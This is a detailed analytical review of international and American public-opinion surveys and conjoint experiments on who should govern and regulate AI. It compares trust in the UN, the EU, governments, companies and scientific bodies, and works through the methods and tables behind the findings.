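Pew does not appear to have repeated its international question about regulating AI, but in spring 2026 it again asked people for their general opinion of the United States and China. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) reports that views of China had improved and views of the United States had worsened across the 20 countries Pew has surveyed every year since 2023. Pew's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) reports that favourable opinion of the United States fell by at least ten points in one year in Indonesia, Italy, Nigeria, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. In four of these countries, at least half of people had trusted the United States to regulate AI in 2025. That trust was closely tied to general opinion of the United States, so it has probably fallen in those countries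 too.

In June 2026, the London consultancy Public First published a poll that asked about AI more directly. It covered over 18,000 people in 15 countries, 13 of which were also in Pew's survey. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists the 15 countries, which did not include China. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that people in 11 of them saw China as the leader in AI, while Americans, Japanese, Indians and Vietnamese put the United States first.

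Polls differ widely on which country Americans think leads in AI. Just over half of the Americans in Public First's poll thought the United States was the dominant AI power. When Pew asked Americans later that month which country was more advanced, 12% said the United States, 36% said China and a third were unsure, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*.

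The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that Public First found people trusted AI models from their own country most, despite the belief that China leads. Japanese models came second, with American ones just behind. China's models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Only 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust an American model, and most of those who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

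By comparison, an average of 43% of people in the 12 other countries in both Pew's and Public First's surveys distrusted the United States to regulate AI. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, but people may well be happier to use American AI than to let the American government regulate it.

Japan's high position also matters for interpreting trust in the EU. Japan's AI models are much less famous abroad than American or Chinese ones, so most people who trusted them were probably judging Japan itself. Evidently, a well-liked country other than the United States or China can win trust on AI without being supranational. Canadians and Australians may have trusted the EU largely because they like it and it is neither American nor Chinese, although Public First asked whose products people trusted and Pew asked about regulators.

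## Surveys that offer Americans and Chinese a list of institutions

Pew asked Americans about their trust in only the EU, China and their own country, so they could not compare these with the UN, a research laboratory or a company. Other surveys have offered Americans lists of such institutions since 2018, and one researcher has run parallel surveys in the United States and China. How high international bodies rank varies considerably with what else is on the list and what respondents expect the chosen institution to do.

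### The American public in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. They worked at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, with funding from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures. In one question, they asked each respondent how much confidence they had in five organisations, picked at random from a list of 13, to manage AI "in the best interests of the public".

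The table combines percentages from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* with average scores from its *Appendix C*, where 0 means no confidence and 3 means a great deal.

| | A great deal or fair amount of confidence (%) | Little or none (%) | Don't know (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations (such as AAAI) | 38 | 40 | 21 | 1.35 |
| Partnership on AI | 39 | 42 | 19 | 1.35 |
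| Technology companies in general | 42 | 45 | 13 | 1.33 |
| An intergovernmental research organisation (such as CERN) | 37 | 44 | 18 | 1.27 |
| Microsoft | 38 | 47 | 15 | 1.24 |
| Amazon | 35 | 50 | 15 | 1.24 |
| Google | 33 | 53 | 14 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 33 | 53 | 14 | 1.20 |
| International organisations (such as the UN and the EU) | 28 | 56 | 15 | 1.10 |
| The UN | 29 | 58 | 13 | 1.06 |
| US federal government | 27 | 60 | 13 | 1.05 |
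| US state governments | 27 | 61 | 12 | 1.05 |
| Facebook | 21 | 65 | 13 | 0.91 |

AAAI is a scientific association for AI researchers, and the Partnership on AI brings together companies, academics and campaign groups. Neither they nor any other institution listed had the confidence of a majority.

The UN came tenth, level with the federal government. Since Americans trusted the UN as much as their own government, their doubts about it can't have come only from a reluctance to hand power to foreigners. CERN, which is also an intergovernmental organisation, came fourth and scored clearly higher than the UN.

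CERN has never been a regulator. Respondents who moved their mouse over its name read that it was a European organisation with the world's largest particle physics laboratory, which does not obviously qualify it to manage AI. It scored about the same as scientific associations that have no governments as members. Respondents seem to have liked the idea of scientists being in charge, and to have cared little whether those scientists worked for an international organisation.

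Zhang and Dafoe also asked who could be trusted to develop AI, using a slightly different list. Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). Confidence was 41% for an international research organisation like CERN, and 30% each for NATO and the US civilian government. The other options were three intelligence agencies, technology companies and a non-profit AI laboratory (with OpenAI as the example).

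Americans gave NATO a higher average score for developing AI (1.17) than they gave the UN for managing it (1.06), but the difference between the two questions could explain this gap without any preference for NATO. Nearly every organisation on both lists scored higher for developing AI than for managing it. CERN, for instance, scored 1.42 for developing AI and 1.27 for managing it, and Microsoft scored 1.40 and 1.24.

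### AI researchers and computer scientists

AI researchers had much more faith in international bodies. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them answered at least part of the survey. They rated how much they would trust various organisations to serve the public if each could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI".

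The table gives average scores on the same scale of 0 to 3, alongside the public's 2018 scores for managing AI. "First degree" means the country where a researcher studied as an undergraduate.

| | US public | All researchers | Researchers working in the US | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations (such as AAAI) | 1.35 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 2.21 |
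| Intergovernmental research bodies (such as CERN) | 1.27 | 2.08 | 1.96 | 2.13 | 2.09 |
| EU | not asked | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.35 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 2.13 | 1.80 |
| UN | 1.06 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.85 |
| Microsoft | 1.24 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| US government | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Chinese government | not asked | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 1.30 |

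The researchers trusted the UN more than the American public did, and the fact that they came from many countries doesn't explain the gap. Those who worked in the United States gave the UN 1.77, and those with American degrees gave it 1.73. Education and politics may explain part of the gap, since people who publish at these conferences are not typical Americans in either respect.

Self-interest may also have raised the scores of scientific bodies. Many of these researchers could belong to an association like AAAI or work at a CERN for AI, so in putting such bodies first they were partly expressing trust in people like themselves. Self-interest can't explain the high scores of the EU and the UN.

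Trusting an international body to shape AI is also different from choosing it as the regulator. *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (Loughlin, 2023) describes a survey of computer science professors at leading American universities by Axios, Generation Lab and Syracuse University. In that survey, 37% chose a new federal "Department of AI", 22% a global organisation or treaty, and 16% Congress. It was conducted four years after the survey on trust, with different people, and trust in the UN could have fallen in the meantime. But the two results are also consistent if American academics think well of international bodies and expect a national agency to get more done.

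### Who should run the most capable systems

In March and April 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gave 2,000 adults on its survey panel a similar choice. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that RAND asked them whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could pick the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above".

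The governments and firms already exist, and firms run the most capable systems. Governments and companies have formed partnerships in other fields, but they would have to set up a new one for AI, and a multinational partnership would also be new. Sargent and colleagues give a body like the IAEA and a CERN for AI as examples of one, although the first would inspect AI systems and the second would run them.

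"None of the above" was the most common answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as no opinion, but some of these respondents may have firmly believed that none of the listed institutions could be trusted. Among those institutions, the multinational and public-private partnerships did best, together attracting more than half of the people who chose one. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

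Sargent and colleagues take this as evidence that many Americans trust "multiparty and international bodies". The combined figure is weaker evidence of trust in international bodies, because a public-private partnership could consist entirely of the US government and American companies such as Google.

The word "operate" also affects how to read the results, because someone who wants companies to run AI systems and a government agency to regulate them would have to choose between the two. The results are better evidence of opinion on a CERN for AI than on an international regulator.

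Of the same respondents, 72% rated the importance of the US leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% gave at least a 6 for how concerned they would be if China led. Slightly more (78%) rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more.

Respondents can consistently want both American leadership and a multinational partnership, because a country can be ahead in a technology without having sole charge of it. The United States has long had the strongest armed forces in NATO, and few Americans would see membership as giving up that lead. Some respondents may have pictured a partnership of allies under American leadership. Others may have wanted American companies to lead but trusted neither the companies nor the government to control the results alone.

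The regression in the paper shows how far these attitudes went together. It estimates the odds that a person picks each option rather than "none of the above":

ln(*P*(option) / *P*(none)) = *a* + *b*₁ × monitoring + *b*₂ × US leadership + *b*₃ × concern about China + terms for age, income and sex.

The three attitudes are ratings out of 10, and each option has its own coefficients. For US leadership, the coefficient is 0.231 for the US government and 0.162 for a multinational partnership, so each extra point raises the odds of choosing the government over the partnership by only about 7% (e^0.069 ≈ 1.07). For concern about China, the coefficients are 0.135 and −0.046, so each extra point raises those odds by about 20%, and moving from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplies them by about six.

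The coefficients can also be used to calculate the chance that a particular kind of person would pick each option. The table shows these chances, as percentages, for three hypothetical women. Any remainder is the chance of picking a foreign government or no oversight, or is due to rounding.

| | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | US government | Private firms | None of the above |
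|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1965–79, household income $50,000–99,999, gives 10 for monitoring, US leadership and concern about China | 38 | 22 | 20 | 6 | 13 |
| The same woman with no concern about China | 63 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Born after 1995, household income under $25,000, gives 10 for all three | 16 | 16 | 37 | 2 | 24 |

The middle-aged woman in the top row is near the top of the scales for valuing American leadership and worrying about China, yet she is nearly twice as likely to choose the multinational partnership as the US government. A young woman on a low income with the same opinions is more likely to choose the US government than any other single option. These estimates are rough, especially so close to the ends of the scales, but they suggest that views on US leadership explain less of the choice than income or hostility to China.

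RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) offers a reason. It found that people who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. Many apparently wanted America to lead because of the technology's benefits, which other countries could share. Worry about Chinese leadership seems to come from feelings about China in general, and is harder to reconcile with support for an organisation that China might join.

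### Americans and Chinese on each other's governments

Parallel surveys in the United States and China by Xiaojun Li, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, showed much more rivalry. In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2026) found that respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the other country's least. Their trust in the EU, technology firms and research institutes fell in between.

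For Americans, this seems to contradict the earlier results, but these surveys asked about a different task. In 2018 the federal government scored below technology companies and research organisations, and in Pew's survey Americans trusted the EU to regulate AI about as much as their own country (43% and 44%). Li's *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (2025), the summary of a talk in Singapore, describes the surveys as measuring trust "to lead global AI governance efforts". Leading international negotiations is a job for a government, so a respondent who trusts Microsoft or a university more than the federal government in most matters might still not want the company or the university to represent the country against China.

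A list that includes a rival country may also make people think as citizens of their own country rather than as customers or voters. Li argues that people trust their own country more than others, and that the gap is largest when they see the other country as hostile. Pew's finding that only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI fits the second claim.

People who thought AI was good for society, and those who supported international cooperation, trusted almost every institution on the list more, including the rival government. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits and cooperation could therefore help to narrow the gap in trust. That is possible, but these surveys are weak evidence for it. Some people are more trusting than others, or more inclined to give high ratings, and would be more positive about AI, cooperation and every institution listed, so telling a suspicious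 person about the benefits of AI might not make them more trusting.

Even if such messages did raise trust, they might not narrow the gap between people's trust in their own government and their trust in its rival. For example, if a person rated her trust in her own government at 7 out of 10 and in the rival at 2, and good news about AI added one point to both, she would still prefer her own government by five points. Her increased trust in the rival could be what matters for an agreement between the two countries, but it would not change her choice of who should lead.

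### What trust in government means in a Chinese survey

Americans can say without risk that they distrust their government, and often do when the party they oppose holds the presidency. In China the same party always governs, newspapers rarely criticise the national leadership, and respondents can't be sure who will see their answers. High trust in the Chinese government could therefore reflect sincere approval, caution, or the lack of any well-known alternative view, and probably reflects all three.

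Caution would also affect what Chinese respondents say about the United States, since distrust is the safe answer during a period of rivalry, as well as a popular one. Opinions of the EU or of research institutes are less sensitive, so caution should distort them less. Caution could exaggerate the gap between the top and bottom of the Chinese ranking without changing the order.

Researchers can use a list experiment to check whether cautious respondents overstate their trust in the government. They show one random group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus "I trust the government to manage AI". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion about the government. Suppose the averages are 1.8 and 2.5. The difference of 0.7 means that about 70% agree with the added statement. If 90% say they trust the government when asked directly,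 about 20 percentage points of that would be exaggeration. The method would be a useful addition to surveys like Li's.

The 2019 survey of researchers gives a little evidence from people under less pressure, since few of its respondents worked in China. Those with a first degree from China still gave the Chinese government 1.30 out of 3, compared with 0.14 from those with American degrees, so fear alone is unlikely to explain Chinese people's trust in their government. But they gave the UN 1.85 and the EU 2.06, whereas Li found that the Chinese public rated their government above the EU. Only 14 to 19 of them rated each institution, and scientists who have moved abroad are an unusual group, so this can't show what people in China would say in private.

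### Scientists, allies or a new agency

More recent American polls have included quite different international bodies. An international scientific body came first in a survey of 2,000 adults by the polling firm Bryson Gillette in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them. They then said who should decide whether and how to develop each.

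In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), international scientific organisations ranked first and national government agencies a very close second. About half of respondents favoured either international or independent scientific organisations. A single "scientific organisations" option would probably have won easily, so the close result partly reflects how the pollster divided the list.

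Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) breaks down the answers by how well people did on a quiz about what AI can already do. International scientific organisations came first among the 24% with high scores, while the 15% with low scores preferred the companies that develop the technology. AI researchers and the public differed in a similar way in 2018 and 2019. However, people who described themselves as experts, or who used AI often, tended to agree with the low scorers and were more open to a role for the companies.

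The poll asked who should decide, but the UN's new scientific panel only assesses evidence, so it does not match what these respondents wanted. Scientists who could forbid a company to build a system would soon face the same political pressure as any regulator. People may like scientific bodies partly because they have rarely seen them use power.

Cooperation between friendly states was less popular. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, polled 1,007 likely voters through online panels. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows that 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. Of the 15 measures the report compares by party, this one had the least support among both Democrats (55%) and Republicans (49%). Controls on exports of AI to adversaries had the support of 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats.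 Respondents may have found shared standards less exciting than a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which 86% wanted.

A much stronger proposal won more support in February 2024, when the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 3,610 registered voters whether the United States should work to create an international organisation to monitor and regulate large AI projects, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy and weapons. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report that three-quarters were in favour, even though the body would have "intrusive powers". Eight in ten wanted a treaty against weapons that fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to enforce it. In the programme's 2025 survey, majorities of both parties again supported a treaty banning such weapons.

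Most of the 20-point gap probably comes from how the polls treated undecided people, not from a preference for intrusive inspections over mild coordination with allies, which would be surprising. In the 2026 poll, 19% neither supported nor opposed coordination, and excluding them raises support from 55% to 68%. About a quarter opposed coordination in that poll, and opposition can't have been much higher in Maryland's.

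The Maryland researchers also gave people a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. The questionnaire for Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included a proposal for the government, or an independent body it had approved, to test AI before its use in important decisions. The first argument in favour convinced 83% of respondents and the first argument against convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. The proposal was approved by 79% and opposed by 20%, with almost nobody undecided, so many respondents evidently approved it despite finding an argument against it convincing.

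Maryland's voters did not have to choose between an international agency and a federal one. Slightly more than seven in ten also wanted a new federal agency for AI, so many must have approved of both. The computer science professors had to pick one, and more of them chose the federal department.

The international agency in the Maryland survey is the closest thing in these polls to a single world authority, but it would have power over only one kind of technology. In the experiment on world government, only 45% of Americans who gave an answer supported even a democratic world government limited to global issues. In the Maryland question, the United States would also take a leading part in creating the agency. Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, and they may not have seen an international body it had helped to design as a loss of control.

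## Two experiments on the design of international AI rules

In the Maryland survey, three-quarters of American voters approved of an international agency to monitor and regulate large AI projects. The question described the whole agency at once, so we can't tell from the result whether voters liked its inspections, its international membership or the comparison with the IAEA. A conjoint experiment can measure the effect of each feature separately, and two teams of political scientists have each run one on international rules for AI.

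### How a conjoint experiment works

As in the experiment on UN reform, respondents repeatedly choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. A feature's marginal mean is how often respondents pick proposals that contain it.

In this invented example, the rules have a purpose (safety or innovation) and a level (international or national), and one respondent makes six choices.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected |
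|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, international | Innovation, national |
| 2 | Safety, national | Innovation, international |
| 3 | Safety, international | Safety, national |
| 4 | Innovation, national | Innovation, international |
| 5 | Safety, international | Innovation, international |
| 6 | Innovation, national | Safety, national |

Six of the twelve proposals are for safety rules. The respondent chose four of them, so the marginal mean for safety is 4/6, or 67%. She chose two of the six innovation proposals (33%), three of the six international ones (50%) and three of the six national ones (50%). She seems to care about the purpose of the rules, not whether they are national or international, although six choices by one person could easily produce this pattern by chance.

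The 67% understates her preference for safety. In pairs 3 and 4, both proposals have the same purpose, so her choice can't depend on it. Each of these pairs adds one chosen and one rejected proposal with the same purpose, which pulls that purpose's marginal mean towards 50%. In the four pairs where the purposes differ, she chose safety three times, or 75%.

Respondents can choose only one proposal in each pair, so this method avoids the acquiescence that can affect yes/no questions. In pair 2, someone who would say yes to both safety rules and international rules must give up one of them.

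The choices also reveal little about any one person's politics. A Chinese respondent who rejects a plan led by China might dislike its subject or enforcement, so she may feel freer to reject it than to criticise her government directly. Both teams also asked respondents to rate each proposal separately, to find out whether people liked what they picked.

### Who should write the rules

For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 adults online in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. These six countries account for more than three-quarters of global investment in AI. Every proposal in the experiment was an international agreement on AI with four randomly varied features.

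| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Countries taking part | 40, 80, 120 or 160 of 195 |
| Who leads the writing | The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | Global, multilateral, domestic or none |
| Subject | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general |

These versions can form 480 different agreements (4 × 5 × 4 × 6), far more than any one respondent could judge.

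People most strongly preferred agreements with many members. Across the six countries, they also preferred the UN as the lead author and strongly supported some form of enforcement. Gallego and colleagues chart the results by country, on scales that put every marginal mean between about 35% and 60%. No single feature therefore guaranteed that people would support or reject an agreement.

The preference for the UN is surprising in the United States and China, where Li found that people trusted their own government most to lead global AI governance. This may be because respondents were choosing between whole agreements. An American may want her government in charge but still expect an agreement written in Washington to serve American companies, and one written in Beijing to serve Chinese companies. Gallego and colleagues suggested beforehand that people might be wary of both powers for this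 reason.

The UN probably also benefited from the limited options for who would write the agreement. When Americans rated 13 organisations in 2018, the UN came behind several companies and scientific bodies. In the 2024 experiment the only alternatives to the UN were governments and the EU, so respondents who would have preferred scientists to write the agreement could not say so.

Leading the drafting of an agreement is also different from running any organisation it creates. The IAEA, for example, was a new organisation, but governments adopted its founding statute at a conference at UN headquarters in 1956. A respondent could want the UN to write the rules and a new agency to enforce them.

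The preference for wide participation makes sense, because AI developers could move to countries that stayed out of an agreement. A similar concern may have made voluntary climate pledges more popular in the 2023 poll. But the computer in the experiment was as likely to combine 160 countries with global enforcement as with no enforcement, while in real negotiations each additional government may insist on weaker terms. The result therefore shows that people would like a broad agreement, but not how much enforcement they would give up to get one.

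Support for "some" enforcement is also hard to interpret. Under domestic enforcement, each government would presumably apply the agreement at home, as states do with many treaties, and no international body would need power over them. Someone who prefers this to no enforcement wants much less than someone who favours global enforcement. The finding is consistent with the experiment on UN reform, in which respondents disliked purely voluntary decisions.

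The features seem to have mattered more in some countries than in others. The charts for Germany and Japan extend down to a choice rate of about 40%, so at least one version was less popular there than any version was in India or Britain. The reason in Japan may be leadership by China, which only 7% of people there trusted to regulate AI in Pew's survey the following year.

### Worries and priorities

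When Gallego and colleagues asked people to rank their concerns about AI, autonomous weapons and job displacement were the most common top choices. In the experiment, however, agreements to protect user data attracted more support than agreements on those issues.

Gallego and colleagues say they are unsure why, but suggest that people may think governance works better for privacy. That seems plausible for weapons, since an army has reason to hide what it is building. For jobs, people may not see the problem as international. A worker who fears losing her job to AI might want retraining or unemployment benefits, which her own government would have to provide.

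People don't necessarily want international rules most for the dangers they fear most. This weakens a common argument in reports on AI polls, that a high level of worry about a danger is evidence that the public wants an international body to deal with it.

Overall support for the proposals was moderate. When respondents rated six proposals one at a time, probably no more than half supported at least four of them, judging by a chart whose scale ends at 50%. Support was somewhat higher among younger and highly educated people. Respondents could not choose national rules instead.

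### National or international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did offer national rules as an alternative. In December 2025 the polling company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults for them through online panels, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The proposals had three features with two versions each. This is the example task that Lundgren and Tallberg publish:

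| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | government authorities | technology firms |
| Level at which it would regulate AI | national | international |

A respondent who wants rules that are both international and aimed at safety has to give up one of the two here. Dynata had told respondents that national rules are "set nationally by each country" and international ones are "agreed internationally by many countries". Each person then judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

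People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. The other two gaps were roughly a quarter as large. People chose international rules about 51.5% of the time and national ones 48.5%, and they chose governments over technology firms by almost the same margin.

The table gives the gaps by country in percentage points. A minus sign means that people preferred the opposite. The last column shows how often people chose an international proposal over a national one.

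| | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national | Wins for international rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 | 56 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 55 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 54 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 54 |
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 53 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 50 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 | 46 |
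| All | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 53 |

The last column corrects for pairs in which both proposals had the same level. Three features with two versions each give eight possible proposals, and the computer never paired a proposal with an exact copy of itself. That leaves 56 possible pairs (8 × 7, counting left and right separately), of which 24, or 43%, match on any given feature. If *w* is the share of people who choose the international proposal when the levels differ, then

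gap = 0.57 × (2*w* − 1).

A gap of 2.9 points gives a *w* of about 53%. For safety, the same calculation gives 61% overall and about 65% in the United States.

So respondents had a substantial preference for safety but only a slight one for international rules. They also chose the proposal on the left 56% of the time. This doesn't bias the results, because the computer placed proposals at random, but a proposal's position on the screen influenced people's choices more than whether its rules were national or international.

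### Whether a majority prefers international rules

International proposals can win more than half of their contests against national ones even when most people prefer national rules, because the choices also depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 out of 100 people slightly prefer national rules but care much more about safety, and the other 40 care most about having international rules. When an international and a national proposal have the same purpose, the 60 choose the national one. When the purposes differ, they choose the safety proposal, which is the international one half the time. If the purposes differ in half of all such pairs, the 60 choose the international proposal 25% of the time. The 40 always choose it, so international proposals win 55% of contests (0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 100%).

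In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, proposals with international rules were chosen 53% of the time. Since people cared much more about safety than about whether the rules were national or international, most of them could still have mildly preferred national rules. The experiment is good evidence that making a proposal international helps it slightly, but not that most people in these countries would choose international rules if the proposals were otherwise identical.

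It also doesn't represent the combined population well. China and India have nearly four-fifths of the seven countries' people, and they disagreed. Weighting the countries by population lowers the international gap from 2.9 points to about 1.2, with a margin of error almost as large. The safety gap falls from 12.5 points to about 5, and the gap in favour of governments rises from 2.9 to about 5.

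These weighted figures depend heavily on India, where the sample was weak. Only 5% of the Indian respondents were in the lowest education group, so Dynata had to give some people much more weight than others. The most heavily weighted person counted 62 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

### China and the United States

China was the only country where people clearly preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to support international governance because of their countries' competitive position. International rules might weaken that position, while people in Brazil or South Africa could see them as their only way to influence American and Chinese companies.

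This explanation fits all seven countries fairly well, but two leading powers are too few to test it. The difference between the United States and Britain is also uncertain. The gap was 3.4 points in Britain and 0.4 in the United States, a difference of 3 points with a margin of error of about three points. Germany, India, Brazil and South Africa differed more clearly from the United States.

Some Chinese respondents may also have chosen national rules because these would leave their own government in charge, whether or not China was ahead in AI. Chinese respondents preferred governments to technology firms by 10.5 points, far more than people elsewhere.

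Different answer options may explain why the American result seems to conflict with the popularity of a multinational partnership in the RAND survey by Sargent and colleagues. One of the alternatives in the RAND survey was the US government, which many Americans distrust and might have avoided. Lundgren and Tallberg offered only "government authorities" and "national level", so an American could choose national rules without seeming to endorse the president.

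The Maryland result is also compatible with having no preference, since most of those voters approved of a federal agency too.

### Workplaces, policing and war

People preferred international rules in all three areas, but the gap was two to three times as large for warfare as for the other two. This table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
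|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Policing | 11.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 13.7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to military AI having the most obvious effects across borders. A country can regulate cameras in its own streets without other countries' agreement, but if it gives up autonomous weapons alone, its enemies may keep theirs. Even so, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare, and Americans again had no clear preference.

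The introduction to the warfare questions may have added to the effect. Lundgren and Tallberg began each topic with a short text on the benefits and risks of AI. The warfare text mentioned "arms races" and compliance with "international laws of war", so respondents had just read that international rules on war already exist. The texts on workplaces and policing mentioned no other countries.

The order of the topics, which was random, also affected the results. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger when a topic came third than when it came first. Since the average gap was 2.9 points, this implies a gap of about 2 points in the first topic people saw and about 5 in the last. The preference for governments over firms rose even more, from less than 1 point in the first topic to between 3 and 5 points in the other two. The preference for safety showed no clear change.

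People may have needed practice before they could consider all three features, or reading about several uses of AI may have made them think more about who should be in charge. Either way, many seem to have formed their opinion on national and international rules during the survey. In a poll with a single question, they would answer without that practice.

### Internationalist attitudes and trust in the UN

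Before the experiment, respondents said how much they agreed that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty. Those who agreed had a sizeable preference for international AI rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference either way.

The second group did not clearly prefer national rules for AI, which is odd because they had just rejected international cooperation at the expense of sovereignty. They may have assumed that their government would be free to refuse rules "agreed internationally by many countries". If so, rules made at the "international level" would appeal to more people than rules made by a supranational body with power over its members.

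Internationalist attitudes were also almost unrelated to trust in one's own government, with a correlation of 0.01 across all respondents. Like the 2017 ComRes results, this suggests that losing faith in national politics is not usually why people support international cooperation.

Trust in the UN made less difference than internationalism. People with more confidence in the UN had a slightly stronger preference for international rules, a difference Lundgren and Tallberg call modest. When they compared people by internationalism, they left out everyone who gave the middle answer, but when they compared people by confidence in the UN, they split the whole sample near the middle. The two internationalism groups were therefore further apart, which would make internationalism look more important even if both attitudes had the same effect.

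Dynata also asked about the UN after the experiment, so the proposals could have influenced the answers. But the proposals didn't mention the UN, so any influence was probably small.

Economic ideology made little difference to any of the preferences, although in Pew's survey people on the left tended to trust the EU on AI more than people on the right did. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about incomes, public ownership and welfare. A nationalist who favours generous welfare would count as left-wing on these questions, which may be why the answers did not predict opinions on international rules.

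People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these, and an 8.6-point stronger preference for governments over firms. The two groups' preference for international rules differed by only 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. A panel with too many graduates would therefore be a bigger problem for the safety result than for the result on international rules.

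### What respondents understood by "international"

Neither experiment can show whether people want a new global body. Gallego and colleagues named only existing countries and organisations. Lundgren and Tallberg named no organisation, so their "international level" could mean a UN agency, a treaty without staff or a new regulator.

International rules could even mean rules made without governments. In half of Lundgren and Tallberg's international proposals, technology firms would develop the regulation, so respondents were judging something closer to worldwide industry standards. Having governments develop the rules instead raised the preference for international rules by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. The increase should have been much larger if people had mainly wanted an organisation of states. Trust in the UN also played only a small role. Most respondents therefore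 probably liked the idea that rules would cover many countries, and didn't have a particular institution in mind.

Gallego and colleagues' respondents distinguished between named leaders, so the popularity of an "international" proposal probably depends on which organisation would run it. American and Chinese respondents might have preferred a UN-led agreement to national rules, or rejected by a wide margin an agreement led by the other country. Either team could test this by also varying who would run the system: the national government, the UN, or a new organisation with the same powers.

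### Are governments out of line with the public?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They place the EU closest to what people want, because its rules emphasise safety, public authority and international cooperation. They say American policy, which emphasises innovation, companies and national flexibility, is the least consistent with public preferences. In their view, China's approach matches those preferences on government authority, only partly on safety, and not on the level at which rules are made.

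Their regression results can be used to check this against opinion in each country. The table shows how often, as a percentage, people are predicted to choose each of the eight combinations.

| Purpose, developer and level | All seven countries | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, governments, international | 59 | 54 | 60 |
| Safety, governments, national | 56 | 58 | 60 |
| Safety, firms, international | 56 | 43 | 57 |
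| Safety, firms, national | 53 | 47 | 57 |
| Innovation, governments, international | 47 | 53 | 43 |
| Innovation, governments, national | 44 | 57 | 43 |
| Innovation, firms, international | 44 | 42 | 40 |
| Innovation, firms, national | 41 | 46 | 40 |

The claim is partly right for the United States. Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation, and the combination that Lundgren and Tallberg compare with current American policy (the bottom row) is as unpopular as any. But nearly all of the mismatch is about safety. Americans would choose safety rules that companies developed for the United States alone 57% of the time, and innovation rules that governments developed at the international level only 43% of the time. They had no clear preference for international rules, so Washington's rejection of "global governance" of AI doesn't conflict with this result.

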